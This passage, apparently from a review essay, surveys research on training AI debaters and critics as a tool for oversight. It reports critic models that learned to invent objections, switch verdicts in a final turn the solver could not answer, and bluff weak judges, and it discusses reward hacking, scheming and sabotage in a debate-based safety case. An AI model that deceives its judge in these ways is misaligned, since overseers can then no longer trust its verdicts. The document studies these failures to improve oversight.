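In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, but the judge performed much worse. They trained Qwen3-30B debaters on easier competition problems and used a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The critic, which always spoke last, learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

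In the longer of the two formats, the critic spoke, the solver replied, and the critic spoke again. The critic learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and incorrect in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

A concession is useful to the judge only if the critic can't take it back. A rule against changing positions, like the one Elasky and colleagues had, would have stopped these reversals but would not have produced honest concessions. A critic bound by its first verdict would lose votes whenever it called a solution correct, so it would learn in training to attack from the start.

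The solver's accuracy still rose throughout training. If a judge accepts, for example, 30 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, the solver does best by being right, even though the judge rejects most answers. Wells and colleagues note that someone who cares only about the quality of the solver's answers might therefore tolerate a dishonest critic. But this judge's verdict can't be used to check a particular answer, because the judge would reject most of the right ones.

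Wells and colleagues blame two features of the setup: the critic spoke last, and its reward gave it no incentive to be honest. They suggest penalizing the critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these fixes would last or whether subtler problems would replace the current ones. Their main results come from a single random seed, but they saw the same pattern develop more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

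Kenton and colleagues' judge may have done better because of the word limits, because it could solve most of the problems itself, or because the problems were harder and left the solver more to learn. Neither experiment separates these explanations. But the judge's ability clearly matters, because when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffing and easily swayed it.

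With the weakened judge, letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy substantially, nearly to the level reached by training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference in preliminary tests. A solver's persistence is thus most useful when the judge can't recognize a bad objection unaided. But the solver also learned to use emphatic and accusatory language in its rebuttals.

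### Does the critic need training at all?

If rewarding the critic stops it from conceding, a developer might reward only the solver. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at the research group Arcadia Alignment looked at whether this would lose anything. They didn't train any models. For each of 28 questions on programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results.

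The researchers imitated training a solver to win by picking the solution the judge liked best out of several, and imitated training a critic by picking the most damaging critique. On the programming problems, the judge's favorite solutions were correct less often than randomly picked ones when there was no critic, but more often when there was one. Selecting the most damaging critiques brought no detectable further gain, which suggests that an ordinary critic, still willing to agree, might be good enough.

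Gould and colleagues call this last result inconclusive, because the stronger the selection, the fewer critiques the estimate rests on. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs also suggest the opposite, since untrained critics did no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible. Over a long training run, a solver can develop habits that get past a fixed critic on every problem. Selecting among 50 solutions to a single question can't produce such habits, as Gould and colleagues acknowledge. An untrained critic may therefore be adequate for checking one answer but not for a long training run.

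Their experiment also showed that being candid in front of a judge can hurt a debater. To save money, they had turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so a critic would often announce an error, realize it wasn't one, and repeat this several times before finding a real flaw. By then the judge was very suspicious of the critic. Rewarding a critic for winning votes would teach it not to retract objections openly. With private reasoning, it can at least discard bad objections before the judge sees them.

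### Earlier training on assigned sides

In the first attempts to train debaters, researchers assigned sides and saw reluctance to argue them as a defect. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained a version of Claude 2 to argue for both answers to questions about a hidden story. The argument for the answer the judge preferred earned a reward, and the other argument received an equal penalty. One outcome Radhakrishnan hoped to avoid was "the model refusing to argue for the incorrect answer".

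The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent over 50 steps of training. However, Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the right answers, so the gain can't all be attributed to the debaters. Greater skill in evenly matched debaters did not strongly affect the judge's accuracy, but a difference in skill between them did.

The NYU Alignment Research Group also reported that Claude 2 and the open-weight models the group tried were too congenial toward the opposing side. Fine-tuning on transcripts of human debates made the group's models briefer, more combative and better at using evidence. These models thus learned some of their persistence by imitating people, before being rewarded for winning.

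Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on earlier debates, then had it write pairs of speeches and trained it to favor whichever speech would leave the judge more confident in its side. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points when copies of the trained model debated each other. Training consultants in a similar way produced no such improvement.

Both speeches in a pair defended the same answer, so this training couldn't reward the model for choosing the right answer or for admitting that it had the wrong one. It could only make the model better at defending whichever answer it was given. Kenton and colleagues' solver chose its own answer, so it could get more reward by switching to the right one.

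### Does trained advocacy spread?

A model that has learned to argue for false answers in debates might also become less honest when a user asks it an ordinary question. Kenton and colleagues didn't test for this, and they leave the effects of debate training on deception, sycophancy and scheming (secretly working against the developer) to future work. Their experiments contain some indirect evidence for and against the possibility.

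A single model played both roles, and learning to raise unfounded objections as the critic evidently didn't ruin its conduct as the solver. Over the same training, it became a more accurate solver and avoided the worst habits of the solver trained without a critic. This is reassuring, but the solver was rewarded for right answers throughout. In an ordinary conversation after training, no such reward would keep it honest.

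More worryingly, in a version of the experiment with only a fifth of the training problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while a mathematical technique works only on some. They warn that a small number of problems on which a trick succeeds could have an outsized effect. However, the new problems were still mathematics problems with the same judge, so the result may not apply to something as different as a conversation about someone's health.

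Kenton and colleagues also cite two studies of other kinds of training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) observed that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment, and Wen and colleagues (2025) showed that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but wrong. Those models were exploiting their graders' mistakes, as a critic does when it invents errors. A debater that accurately quotes a story to support its assigned answer isn't exploiting a mistake, because the developer asked for a one-sided case and the judge knows that. If dishonesty spreads from debates to other settings, false claims about the evidence seem a more likely cause than assigned conclusions.

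Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model only to solve problems, another to solve problems and criticize solutions, and a third to defend assigned answers with verified quotations. They could then give all three a user's correct homework and ask for an honest review. If the second copy reported more imaginary mistakes than the first, its habits as a critic would have carried over to ordinary reviews.

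### Do honest debaters need dishonest opponents?

One might accept some risk of this kind because an honest debater needs practice against good lies. If its opponents lie badly, it can win without learning to explain a subtle flaw to the judge. Radhakrishnan's results give this concern some support, since uneven skill hurt the judge most. The failures of Kenton and colleagues' untrained critics also give it some support, while Gould and colleagues' null result counts slightly against it.

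Even if the argument is right, the debater that becomes skilled at lying can be a separate model that the developer never releases. Kenton and colleagues estimate that separate debaters would double the memory needed for the models' weights. That is a real drawback, but separate models would keep the two roles from interfering with each other.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside the company won't sabotage it. The argument requires a debate game in which both sides do best by being honest, and training must bring the debaters close to this honest strategy. Training fails to do this if a model avoids trying certain winning arguments because it doesn't want them reinforced, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

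A protocol with assigned sides can't meet the requirement, because one debater in every debate has to defend a wrong answer. The protocols that Kenton and colleagues and Wells and colleagues used can't meet it either, because they reward an unfounded objection more than a concession. Buhl and colleagues were thinking of prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator benefits from agreeing with a true claim. That protocol has had little practical testing so far. Guan and Hou tried it with reinforcement learning in *When Debate Fails*, and subtitled the paper a study of "incentive misalignment".

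Buhl and colleagues also define honesty narrowly, as giving correct answers. A model could meet this definition while leaving out important facts, and they acknowledge that debates may miss statements that are true but subtly misleading.

They also don't assume that honesty will last once training ends. In their plan, the developer keeps running debates on the agent's answers and actions while it is in use, and keeps training it on the results. They limit the argument to settings where a few mistakes can't do great harm. A developer who trains a model through debate and then releases it as an ordinary assistant, with no debates to check its answers, would have none of these protections.
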